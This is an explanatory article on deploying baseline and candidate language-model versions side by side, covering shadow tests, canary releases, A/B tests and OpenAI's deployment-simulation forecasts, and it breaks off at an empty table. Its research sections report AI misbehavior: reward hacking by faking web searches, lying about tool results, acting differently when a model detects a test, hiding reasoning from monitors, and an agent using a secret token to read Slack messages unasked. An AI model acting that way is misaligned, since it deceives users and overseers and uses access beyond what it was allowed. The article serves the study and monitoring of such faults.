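# Running conservative and experimental AI model versions side by side in deployment

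## What it means to run two versions of a model side by side

Running two versions of a model side by side means keeping a trusted version in service while a changed one handles copies of real requests, a small share of users, or one arm of an experiment. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do this because they change their products often and cannot fully predict what a change will do. The trusted version is called the baseline, and the changed version, which they are still deciding whether to release, is called the candidate. Each is a variant, meaning a complete configuration for answering users, made up of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the system prompt (the developer's instructions placed before every conversation), the settings and the serving software.

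A candidate can differ from its baseline by a single instruction in the system prompt. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added one to its programming tool, Claude Code, because its latest model, Opus 4.7, was wordy. The instruction told the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" (a tool call is a step such as opening a file or running a command) and to keep final answers under about 100 words unless the task needed more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, staff had tested the change for several weeks and found that it made nothing worse. Later, while investigating complaints about quality, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

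The post doesn't mention a trial on a share of users before the release. Anthropic promised to gradually roll out any future change that might reduce the model's intelligence. The text below describes the stages that one instruction could have gone through.

### From test set to rollback

Before anyone outside the company uses the candidate, the developer evaluates it offline by running it on a stored set of test cases and scoring the answers. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) recommends 50 to 200 cases, few enough to run at every change, and gives a reason to test even a one-line change to a prompt. Commey added generic rules to the prompts of two small open models. One of them, Qwen 2.5 7B, fell from 26 passes out of 30 to 9 on a task that required answers with citations to supplied documents. Thirty cases cannot show how often this happens in real products, but a drop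 of 17 is unlikely to be chance. The weakness of offline evaluation is that people can only test for failures they have thought of. Anthropic's weeks of clean results, for example, came from the evaluations it had chosen to run.

In a shadow test, the candidate answers copies of real requests, live or replayed, and no user sees its answers. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on releasing software, describes this as traffic teeing. The production system replies to the user, while engineers discard the candidate's replies or compare them with the production system's. A shadow test of the Claude Code instruction could have shown how much shorter the answers became and whether the code still ran, but not whether programmers found the terse messages harder to follow, since no programmer would have read them.

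In a canary release, the candidate serves a small share of real users' traffic for a limited time, and the operator then judges whether it is "meaningfully worse" than the version beside it (Davidovič and Beyer, *Canary Analysis Service*, 2018). If it is not, the operator raises its share step by step, on a schedule called the ramp. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) suggests, for instance, starting with ten percent of traffic and rolling back automatically if the measurements deteriorate. It argues for this stage because a fix can do well on a curated test set and badly on the unusual documents that real customers send.

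An A/B test can use the same machinery to measure the effect of a change. The operator randomly assigns users to the baseline or the candidate, so if outcomes differ by more than chance would explain, the change is the likely cause. *Canary Release* (2014), an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, advises keeping A/B tests separate from canary releases. A canary release is meant to detect problems and should finish in minutes or hours, while an A/B test may need days to gather enough data. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) treats randomized experiments as the standard for deciding whether a change to a conversational product improves engagement, but notes that each one uses up traffic and competes for a limited slot.

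In a full release, all users get the candidate, which becomes the baseline for the next change. Once real users start to receive the candidate, the operator can roll back at any point, returning all traffic to the old baseline.

| Stage | Who sees the candidate's output | What the developer can measure | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluation | Developers and graders | Scores on chosen test cases | None to users |
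| Shadow test | Developers and graders | Behavior on real requests, without users' reactions | Very little, if the candidate's tools cannot act on the world and the logs stay private |
| Canary release | A small share of users | Errors, speed, complaints, early signs of quality | Real, for a few people and a short time |
| A/B test | A random group of users | Differences in ratings, usage and outcomes | Real, for that group, often for days |
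| Full release | Everyone | Trends over time, with no baseline running alongside | Real, for everyone |
| Rollback | Nobody, once it is complete | Whether the problem goes away | Damage from earlier answers remains |

The table lists measurements of different things, not better and better measurements of the same thing. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) shows this with an invented example about email, in which users copy a draft if it is usable. The baseline and the candidate both succeed on 90% of routine requests, but on difficult ones the candidate succeeds 70% of the time and the baseline 30%. The candidate's routine drafts are also more often excellent, and an excellent draft encourages the user to bring something harder next. Each model starts with 100 users making routine requests, and 90 of them return. In the second round, the baseline receives 80 routine requests and 10 difficult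 ones, while the candidate receives 10 routine and 80 difficult. The baseline succeeds on 83.3% of these requests and the candidate on 72.2%. Over both rounds, the success rates are about 87% for the baseline and 81% for the candidate.

So an A/B test on this measure would favor the model that is no better at either kind of request and much worse at one. Offline evaluation and replay avoid this error by giving both models the same prompts, but they miss the change in what people ask for. Li shows that A/B tests and same-prompt comparisons must agree when, roughly, the candidate's lead on identical prompts is large compared with how much users' requests shift and how much the candidate's own performance varies across requests.

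### What can make one variant differ from another

The system prompt is one of several parts that alter behavior, as is reasoning effort, the setting for how long a model works on a problem before it answers. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code from high to medium because long thinking sometimes made the program look frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had given slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits. Users preferred the higher intelligence, and Anthropic reversed the decision on April 7, with the model's weights unchanged throughout.

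Routing and hardware can produce a variant that nobody intended. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that a routing error affected 16% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 in the worst hour of August 31, 2025. In the same weeks, misconfigured servers running on Google's TPU chips corrupted some output, and a compiler fault affected a smaller model, Haiku 3.5, for almost two weeks. Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of chip and aims for the same quality on all of them.

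Hardware can affect a model's results even when it works correctly. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four small models under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size (how many requests the machine handles together). The models always picked the most probable next token (the word fragment in which models read and write), which in theory fixes the answer. For one reasoning model, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems still varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, and answer length varied by about 9,000 tokens. The cause was rounding. Computers that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different sums, and in a long chain of reasoning one changed token leads to others. On a larger mathematics test the same model's accuracy varied by only about 1 point, so the 9-point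 figure is probably due in large part to the small number of problems in the first test. Still, if a developer runs the candidate on new machines and the baseline on old ones, the comparison also measures differences between the machines.

New weights are the hardest change to inspect. An engineer can read a line of prompt, but nobody can predict a model's behavior by reading billions of altered numbers. Each major update to ChatGPT involves new post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of ideal responses written by people or other models, then apply reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces responses to a prompt, and the training system scores them and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring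 responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

The score is the reward signal. OpenAI combines several, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the balance among them shapes the finished model. Because any such score is only a proxy for what the developer wants, training can produce a model that raises the score without doing what the designers meant it to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI uses users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to help judge a candidate in an A/B test, and in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, it also used them as a reward signal. When developers have trained a candidate on user ratings, good ratings in its trial are weaker evidence that it is better.

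Weights also take longer to fix than prompts. In the Google podcast episode *The One with Parker Barnes, Felipe Tiengo Ferreira, and AI*, two people who work on the safety of Gemini models said that a company can easily update system instructions at any time. Even a small extra round of post-training takes weeks, and deploying the result takes hours or days more.

### A method from web software

Language-model developers adopted these stages from people who ran websites. *Canary Release* cites Jez Humble and Dave Farley's book *Continuous Delivery* for a description of the canary method, and traces the name to the caged canaries that miners carried underground because toxic gas would kill the birds first. According to *Canary Release*, Facebook's first canary went only to its own employees. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) cites 2013 work by Kohavi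 and colleagues on the statistics of online experiments.

Sadeghian and colleagues add that canaries for machine-learning models have had little formal study in settings where the data shift over time. Their simulations used prediction models, not chatbots. When each retraining was penalized only as much as one wrong prediction, removing the canary stage, and with it the possibility of rollback, improved the overall result on 11 of 13 data streams. This may be partly because a canary delays good updates along with bad ones.

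Conventional software is also easier to evaluate. Brendan Burns of Microsoft, whose team built the Azure Copilot assistant, told TechTarget that the old rule was to run the tests, and "if it's green, you release it." New models and prompts rarely give a clean "working" or "broken" signal, Burns argued in *Safe Evaluation and Rollout of AI Models* (2025). Almost any change improves some answers and worsens others, so the team has to judge the balance over a great many answers.

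The same variant does not always give the same answer to the same prompt. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports 80 different answers from one large open model that was asked to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, again with the most probable token chosen at every step. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens; then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The main cause was the load on the server, which changes the batch size and therefore the rounding. Special software made all 1,000 responses identical but ran more slowly. Without it, a single difference between the baseline's answer and the candidate's is not evidence that the change had any effect, so the developer has to compare many answers from each.

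Even then, there may be no single correct answer to check outputs against. Commey points out that two sentences can name Paris as the capital of France in different words and both be right, and that a brief reply can suit one reader but not another. String matching cannot settle such cases, so developers use human graders or other language models, both of which make mistakes.

The largest difference for safety is that a web server crash appears in the log as an error, while a chatbot's fluent, dangerous advice appears as a successful request. It can also be unclear whether a failure is a safety problem or a quality problem. Ferreira raises this question about sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree, in the Google episode, and says that nobody can predict every way a model will fail.

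### The safety case and what it depends on

One of three claims supporting side-by-side deployment as a safety practice is that it limits exposure to faults. In Google's example of an ordinary web service, a faulty version that fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of traffic causes 1% of all requests to fail. This calculation works for faults that do about the same small amount of damage each time. Google excludes incidents such as data leaks, and a chatbot encouraging one person to self-harm should be excluded too.

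Running both versions at once is meant to remove the effect of time. People use a service differently on a Monday than on a weekend, so a before-and-after comparison can make a difference in timing look like an effect of the change. Anthropic's experience in spring 2026 illustrates the difficulty. Three changes reached different groups of users on different dates, and together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline that Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

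Finally, an operator who keeps the baseline running can return users to it without first working out what went wrong, although this doesn't undo anything people have already done on the experimental model's advice. The speed of a rollback depends on preparation. If two complete copies of the system are kept ready, the operator can roll back with a single change to a router, but this requires twice as many machines. OpenAI needed around 24 hours to roll back GPT-4o in April 2025.

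How useful these claims are for language models depends on three questions. First, can developers detect divergence when it affects tone or judgment but does not change the error rate? Divergence here means a systematic difference in behavior between two variants that receive the same kinds of request. Second, can developers use data, ratings or further training to transfer what they learn from a candidate to the baseline without also transferring the candidate's faults? Third, what do the published incidents show, especially those in which a developer went through the stages and still released a worse model?

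## Testing a candidate on real conversations before anyone sees its answers

A shadow test can send the candidate a copy of each live request as it arrives (live shadowing) or have it answer saved conversations later (replay). Live shadowing exposes the candidate to current requests and the load of the real service, but the operator has to run a second system throughout the test. Replay runs outside the live service, and the developer can test every new candidate on the same conversations. However, those conversations are always somewhat out of date, and the files, web pages and search results that the original model used may have changed since.

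### Live shadowing of a filter

Cisco uses both methods on its guardrails, which are filters that read what goes into and comes out of a customer's language model and block attacks. Updating a filter is risky because the retrained version may block harmless prompts that the old one let through. Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* that Cisco's engineers never edit a version already in service. They install the new version next to it, and they typically keep a production version and a shadow version running at all times. Because the old version is unchanged, they can roll back quickly.

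Staff first replay a curated set of stored prompts through the new detection model and the current version. Security analysts and the model's owners study where the two disagree and correct systematic errors, for instance by adding hand-written text patterns that match a known attack. The new version then enters production in shadow mode, where staff watch for a rise in the share of prompts it flags. They move customers over gradually if the changes in the false positive rate, the share of real attacks caught, and the overall flag rate are acceptable. The process takes several days to several weeks. Hand-written patterns have more predictable effects, so live shadowing is optional for them.

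Swanda and colleagues describe the design but do not report how many bad updates the shadow stage caught. Still, a filter suits this kind of test because its output is a verdict, so engineers can compare two versions by counting the prompts that receive different verdicts.

A chatbot is harder to shadow because its output is text and because, after the first exchange, the user is responding to what the baseline wrote. The candidate therefore has to continue a conversation that another model shaped, whether it shadows that conversation live or is tested on a replay.

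### Replaying stored conversations, step by step

OpenAI calls its replay method Deployment Simulation. The company introduced it in June 2026 in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give the technical details. If Y is the model in service and X is the candidate, the method has five steps:

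1. Researchers draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with Y. For each one, they keep the conversation up to and including that message and delete the rest. They call the part they keep the prefix.
2. X writes the next reply to each prefix.
3. An automated auditing system searches X's replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet. (Model diffing has a similar aim, but looks for differences of any kind.)
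4. Researchers add any new misbehavior to their list, write a grader for each item, and freeze the graders. A grader is a set of instructions that tells another language model what to look for. The share of X's replies that it flags is the forecast.
5. If the company releases X, researchers run the same graders on X's real conversations and compare the results with the forecasts.

Freezing the graders matters because a rate can also change when somebody rewrites the instructions for measuring it.

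Williams and colleagues write r_c(X → Y) for the rate of misbehavior c when model X writes the next reply in conversations taken from model Y. They use this rate to forecast r_c(X), the actual rate after X's release.

To score a forecast, they divide the larger of the two rates by the smaller, which they call the symmetric multiplicative error:

error = max(forecast / actual, actual / forecast)

A perfect forecast scores 1. Forecasting 10 cases when there are 20 scores 2, and so does forecasting 20 when there are 10. The researchers prefer a ratio because they care most about harms that turn out to be several times more or less common than expected. To avoid dividing by zero when a grader flags nothing, they compute each rate as (K + ½) / (N + 1), where K is the number of flagged replies and N is the total.

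Hateful content from GPT-5.4 is a typical case. When GPT-5.4 continued conversations from GPT-5.2, the grader flagged 25.1 replies per 100,000. After the release, it flagged 39.0 per 100,000, so the prediction was too low by a factor of about 1.6. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2's rate of 17.9 would have given an estimate that was too low by a factor of about 2.2.

### How accurate the forecasts were

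The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They come from the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason at length before they answer. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven involve disallowed content, such as help with violent crime, and nine involve misaligned conduct, such as claiming to have finished work that the model has not done. The researchers analyzed the earlier releases in retrospect.

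The GPT-5.4 forecasts were a fairly strict test, though a little less strict than "pre-registered" in OpenAI's announcement suggests. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Nobody could have fitted the new forecasts to the results, but OpenAI did not have them when it decided to launch.

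The simplest forecast is whether a misbehavior will become more or less common. OpenAI's older method, Challenging Prompts, tests each model on real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. The simulation can be compared with this method on 27 cases, covering nine kinds of disallowed content across three model changes. In 13 of them, the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7.

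Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts, the older method, concern extremist content. No model had failed any of its extremism prompts, so it showed no change, and the researchers counted that as a wrong answer. Without extremism, the simulation still does better, scoring 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10 for Challenging Prompts, but that is very few cases. There is also a good argument for counting the three misses, because being unable to detect a change is a real weakness in a test.

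OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5× in the forecast rates. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. Some errors were much larger. The table shows six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, including some of the best and worst, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Error of the forecast | Error of assuming no change |
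|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0× | 3.2× |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0× | 1.6× |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× | 2.2× |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7× | 1.1× |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |

The first row is probably the best evidence for the method. GPT-5.4 misstated what its tools had returned, or invented results, about three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the simulation predicted this increase almost exactly. Challenging Prompts could not have predicted it because it covers only disallowed content.

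Taken together, however, the forecasts were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same. Williams and colleagues had chosen this as their main test. For each category they computed

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

where p is the forecast rate and K is the number of flagged replies among N real ones. The score is lower when the forecast makes the actual count less surprising. The simulation had the lower score in 11 of 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse, with p = 0.66. In other words, if neither way of forecasting had any real advantage, chance would produce a result at least this favorable to the simulation about two times in three.

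The comparison with Challenging Prompts went better, with lower scores in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). But the team found and corrected errors in the inputs after seeing the outcomes, and it says this result should not count as confirmation.

A forecast of "no change" was hard to beat partly because GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2 in many categories. The simulation was closer than "no change" in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues argue that large changes matter most for a decision about release, which seems right. But the developer only learns which rates changed after the release. Before then, a forecast of a large increase could be a real warning or an error in the simulation, and OpenAI acknowledges that occasional large errors make every such forecast harder to trust.

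### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

The last row of the table concerns a fault that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model would open its browser tool, use it as a calculator, and behave as though it had searched. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking. It was the only significant new kind of misalignment that the researchers knew of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. When they later simulated GPT-5.1's release, their automated audit found the fault. Running the audit at the time would have revealed it before any user encountered it. This is encouraging, but it is only one retrospective success, and the fault was fairly common.

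With GPT-5.4, the simulation gave 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2. To find out why, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again, this time on prefixes from its own real conversations. If replay reproduced the live service perfectly, this run, written 5.4 → 5.4, would give the same rates as the service itself. Any gap is environment error, which comes from differences between the test setup and production, such as different software for generating replies or tools that return different results. The gap between the 5.4 → 5.4 run and the original 5.4 → 5.2 run is prefix error, which comes from using conversations with the older model. The two multiply to give the full error:

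r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The two sources of error can also cancel. Suppose the forecast is 10 cases, replaying the model on its own conversations gives 20, and the actual number is 10. Each error is a factor of 2, but they run in opposite directions, so the forecast matches the actual number.

For GPT-5.4, the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mostly from the test setup. With a perfect setup, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5×. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from the live service, which they have since fixed. Errors from the test setup are easier to reduce than errors from changes in what people ask, because engineers can make the setup more realistic but cannot know what people will ask next month.

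Prefix error still matters. Misbehavior rates varied from week to week while the same model was in service, and the median variation was larger than the median change from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt during those weeks explain some of this variation. The researchers drew their prefixes from a long period and now think the most recent conversations would have been better.

A developer can measure environment error before a release by replaying the current baseline on its own conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the July release, reports a median error of 1.2× for GPT-5.5 on this check. OpenAI also compared replays of GPT-5.6 Sol with replays of GPT-5.5, so that a flaw affecting both would largely cancel out. It forecast about the same amount of disallowed content overall. Disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%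 of replies, and disallowed replies about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI judged that the increase in sexual content did not materially change the model's risk because the rate remained low.

In the same document, OpenAI admits a problem with the fifth step. It had published forecasts for GPT-5.5 but then changed the simulation too much to compare them fairly with what happened. It promises to make such checks a priority. For now, the published evidence that the forecasts come true is mainly from GPT-5.4 and the retrospective studies of earlier models.

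### Whether the model can tell that it is in a test

A model is also less likely to recognize replayed conversations as a test than questions written for the purpose. Models can often tell when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave better when they can. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, its good results are a poor guide to how it will behave with real users. OpenAI reports that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations.

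Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. It labeled 5.4% of real conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.1% of simulated ones and between 98.9% and 100% of each group of traditional tests. It usually recognized the traditional tests by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file named solution.py. In most of the real conversations it mislabeled, users were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with school assignments.

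The researchers also had a model search GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, for explicit statements that it was in an alignment test. These appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones, but in 27% of a set of tests for scheming. Metagaming, meaning any reasoning about how graders or overseers will judge the answer, appeared in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.076% of simulated ones, and 62% to 76% of the alignment tests.

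In these measurements, GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier conversations. A real candidate has to continue conversations in which a different model wrote the previous replies, and it might detect the change in style. So the match between 5.4% and 5.1% shows that replay does not look artificial in itself, but it is weaker evidence about whether replay looks artificial to a new model.

### Simulating tools for agents

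Replay is much harder for agents, which carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and calling online services. One task can involve hundreds of these actions, and each result depends on the state of the outside world at that moment, which is often impossible to recreate exactly. Giving an unreleased candidate access to live systems would risk the kind of harm the test is meant to predict, such as leaked data or deleted files.

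OpenAI's answer is to have a second language model play the part of the tools. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's programming agent. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, and GPT-5.5 was the candidate. When GPT-5.5 issued a command, the simulator produced a response, drawing on four sources:

- the original conversation, so that an identical command could get an identical result, including any failure
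- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated environment where the simulator could run commands
- a database of earlier tool calls and the responses to them
- read-only access to network services

To test realism, the researchers showed a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, the beginning of a task with one real and one simulated ending, and asked it to pick the real one. Without the extra sources, it picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The same model ran the simulator and judged the results, so a more capable judge might still see differences. The team also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own tasks and found rates of misalignment close to the real ones. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI had a forecast that it would be more misaligned in most categories.

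By September 2026, OpenAI was using the method on a far more capable model, GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation on 54,218 internal Codex tasks, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the comparison. A monitor rated each result for severity from 0 to 4, where 3 means an action that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, and Sol received 73. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret access token from the settings of a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking for permission. Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, although it received fewer overall.

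The gap of 34 to 73 severe flags is too large to be chance, but evaluation awareness makes it harder to interpret. Astra's reasoning showed signs of this awareness in 9.6% of the tasks, against 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work, which several models had done. When OpenAI left out tasks where either model showed these signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. But this removes only the awareness that a model writes down. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information there. OpenAI gives more weight to the judge test, in which the simulated ending won 42.6% of the time, fairly close to 50% but worse than the earlier 49.5%. Astra probably behaved better than Sol on these tasks, but the simulation was less convincing than the one for GPT-5.2's chats. The tasks also came from OpenAI's own staff,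 whose work differs from that of its customers.

### A version for outside researchers

Only the developer has the private conversations needed for replay. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a public substitute, WildChat, a set of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its participants got free access to older ChatGPT models and agreed to have their conversations published. Sheahan and Carroll had newer OpenAI models write a new final reply for about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misalignment with those in real use.

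WildChat worked better than its age would suggest. In Williams and colleagues' version of the analysis, its average error was 2.4×, compared with 1.75× for recent private data. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would do better were right about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Replaying WildChat conversations also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, although the original conversations took place more than a year before that model existed. This is good evidence that replay can reveal a new model's own faults, rather than only reproducing what was already in the old conversations.

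It did much worse on faults involving tools and longer tasks, such as falsely claiming to have finished a job. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. Outsiders also can't usually see a model's chain of thought. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behavior rose only from 3.6× to 4.0×, but forecasts of concealed uncertainty became about three times worse.

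Public data also lets researchers compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four laboratories and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. Everyday chats may therefore contain some signal about dangerous behavior. But Sheahan and Carroll suggest the rankings may instead agree because Petri's overall score largely reflects ordinary faults, such as making things up or complying too readily. They add that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI's models.

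### What replay leaves out

Deployment Simulation currently produces one reply per conversation, so the user cannot object to it, follow its advice or, as in Li's email example, bring a harder request next. The researchers simulated several turns in early experiments, but their forecasts did not noticeably improve. This is somewhat reassuring about the 20 categories on average, but less so about harms that build up between one person and one model.

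Emotional reliance, where a model encourages unhealthy dependence on itself, seems likely to depend on the model's earlier replies in a conversation. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 10.6 per 100,000, lower than the 12.6 for GPT-5.2, but the actual rate was 32.1. Williams and colleagues do not attribute this miss to the single-reply design, and environment error may account for much of it. Still, one would expect this kind of miss if the harm depends on earlier replies from the same model.

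The method also cannot reliably detect rare faults. OpenAI says that its experiments could not measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million, and the audit would then have to notice that single case. The method provides even weaker assurance about entirely new faults. After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers audited about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind of misalignment. They calculate that this rules out only faults more common than about one in 35,000, assuming the audit never misses a fault that appears at least ten times. A much rarer fault could still affect many people if the model has hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI therefore continues to use adversarial tests, in which people or other models try to provoke the worst behavior.

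More data would help with rare faults, but less with faults that depend on new abilities. People tend to ask a model for things they believe it can do. If a candidate can operate a bank account or run unattended for a week and its predecessor could not, conversations with the predecessor will contain few requests that use those abilities. The graders also depend on current models, because they detect some kinds of deception by reading the chain of thought. They will miss more deception if future models reason less openly, and Astra's results suggest that this has already begun.

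Privacy limits what a developer may replay. OpenAI removed identifying information automatically, used only conversations from users who let the company use their data to improve models, and published only aggregate figures. For the ChatGPT study it also left out Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, business accounts, traffic from other companies' software, and any conversation with an attached file. The forecasts therefore cover only part of ChatGPT use, and a sample of any size could miss a fault that mainly affects people who upload medical records or contracts. Privacy also limits live shadowing at Cisco, where Swanda and colleagues use synthetic or previously captured prompts when customers do not allow the use of their own.

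## Releasing a change to a small share of traffic first

Replay can show what a candidate would write, but not what people do after reading it. To find that out, a developer has to give the candidate's answers to some users, and a canary release limits how many. A router assigns each request to a variant, a control group runs the baseline alongside the candidate, and the operator follows a rule for when to widen, hold or reverse the release.

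### Assigning traffic to a variant

In the simplest arrangement, the router randomly sends a small share of requests, say 5%, to the candidate. The operator can also make the assignment sticky, so that all requests from one conversation or one user go to the same variant. A common way to do this is to use a hash function to turn each user's ID into a number that looks random but is always the same for that ID. Users whose numbers fall in the lowest 5% of the range get the candidate. If the operator later raises the cutoff to 10%, more users get the candidate and those who already had it keep it.

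Some operators hand-pick the first users, such as employees or partners. These people differ from other users, so a difference in results may not come from the change.

The smallest possible share can depend on the number of servers. CloudKitchens, a company that processes food orders, at first set the share by how many servers ran each version. Dauginis and Chen explain in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* that a service with two servers got one extra server for the new version and one for the old, so a quarter of its traffic went to untested code. The company then set the percentages in the router, which let it start with a much smaller share. The router can also cause faults, as when Anthropic misrouted Sonnet 4 requests in 2025.

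### Comparing the candidate with a control group

Google's Canary Analysis Service evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes a day. According to Davidovič and Beyer, a release tool first installs a change on part of a system. It then sends the service a list of the machines or processes with the change (the canary), a list of those without it (the control), and the period to compare. The service collects measurements from both groups and runs a set of checks, such as whether the canary crashes significantly more often. If any check fails, the service returns FAIL, and the release tool can roll back the change or alert an engineer. Google requires at least five minutes of data. The service returns no probability or confidence score because its designers did not want every release tool to apply its own threshold.

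Running both groups at once removes the effect of time, but both can still get worse together, for example if the canary overloads a database that the control also uses. Google therefore recommends setting absolute limits as well.

The control should also resemble the canary in size and age. CloudKitchens starts new servers running the old version at the same time as the canary's servers and compares the two groups. Its long-running servers would be a poor control because a newly started server uses memory and caches differently from one that has been running for days.

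CloudKitchens reports that canaries blocked more than 1,100 bad releases in the third quarter of 2025. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, reports an estimate by the navigation company Waze that canaries can prevent a quarter of its incidents. These are the companies' own figures, and nobody can observe the outage that a blocked release would have caused. Google's team considered ignoring some failed verdicts at random to measure the effect, but expected the result to be too noisy. The figures also come from conventional software, so they are much weaker evidence that canaries would detect when a chatbot has started giving worse advice.

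Engineers can also defeat the system. At Google, some engineers have ignored a failed canary and released broken software. The service learns from past releases which variations are normal, so an engineer who keeps retrying a dangerous release can eventually make it treat the fault as normal.

### When a conversation or task changes hands

The comparison depends on keeping the two groups separate. Google gives the example of a client that sends two requests. The canary handles the first, and its response changes the second, which goes to the control. The control's results then partly reflect the canary's behavior. At CloudKitchens, some faulty releases changed shared data to a format that the old version could not read, so the canary had fewer errors than the control.

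With a chatbot this happens whenever the router switches versions mid-conversation, because each reply becomes part of the next prompt. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with nine models. One model wrote every reply except the last, and a second model wrote the last. The researchers compared the resulting score with the second model's score when it had written the whole conversation.

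On a test in which users add instructions over three turns, the switch changed the success rate by −8 to +13 percentage points. GPT-5 nano, a small model, did 13 points better when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the earlier replies. Of the 72 possible switches, 18 had a statistically significant effect, while chance alone would produce about four. On a second test, with questions about a passage of text, switches within the GPT-5 family made almost no difference. Switching between successive versions of one model may therefore affect results less than switching between models from different companies. But GPT-5 nano also did about 10 points better on the first test when it followed GPT-5.2, so a developer can't assume the effect is small.

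The evidence is stronger for agents. Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, ran coding agents on 500 real software problems and switched models partway through. The second model received the full history of the first model's work, along with the files it had edited. The table shows the share of problems solved, averaged over seven switching points.

| Switch in mid-task | Weaker model alone | Stronger model alone | With the switch |
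|---|---|---|---|
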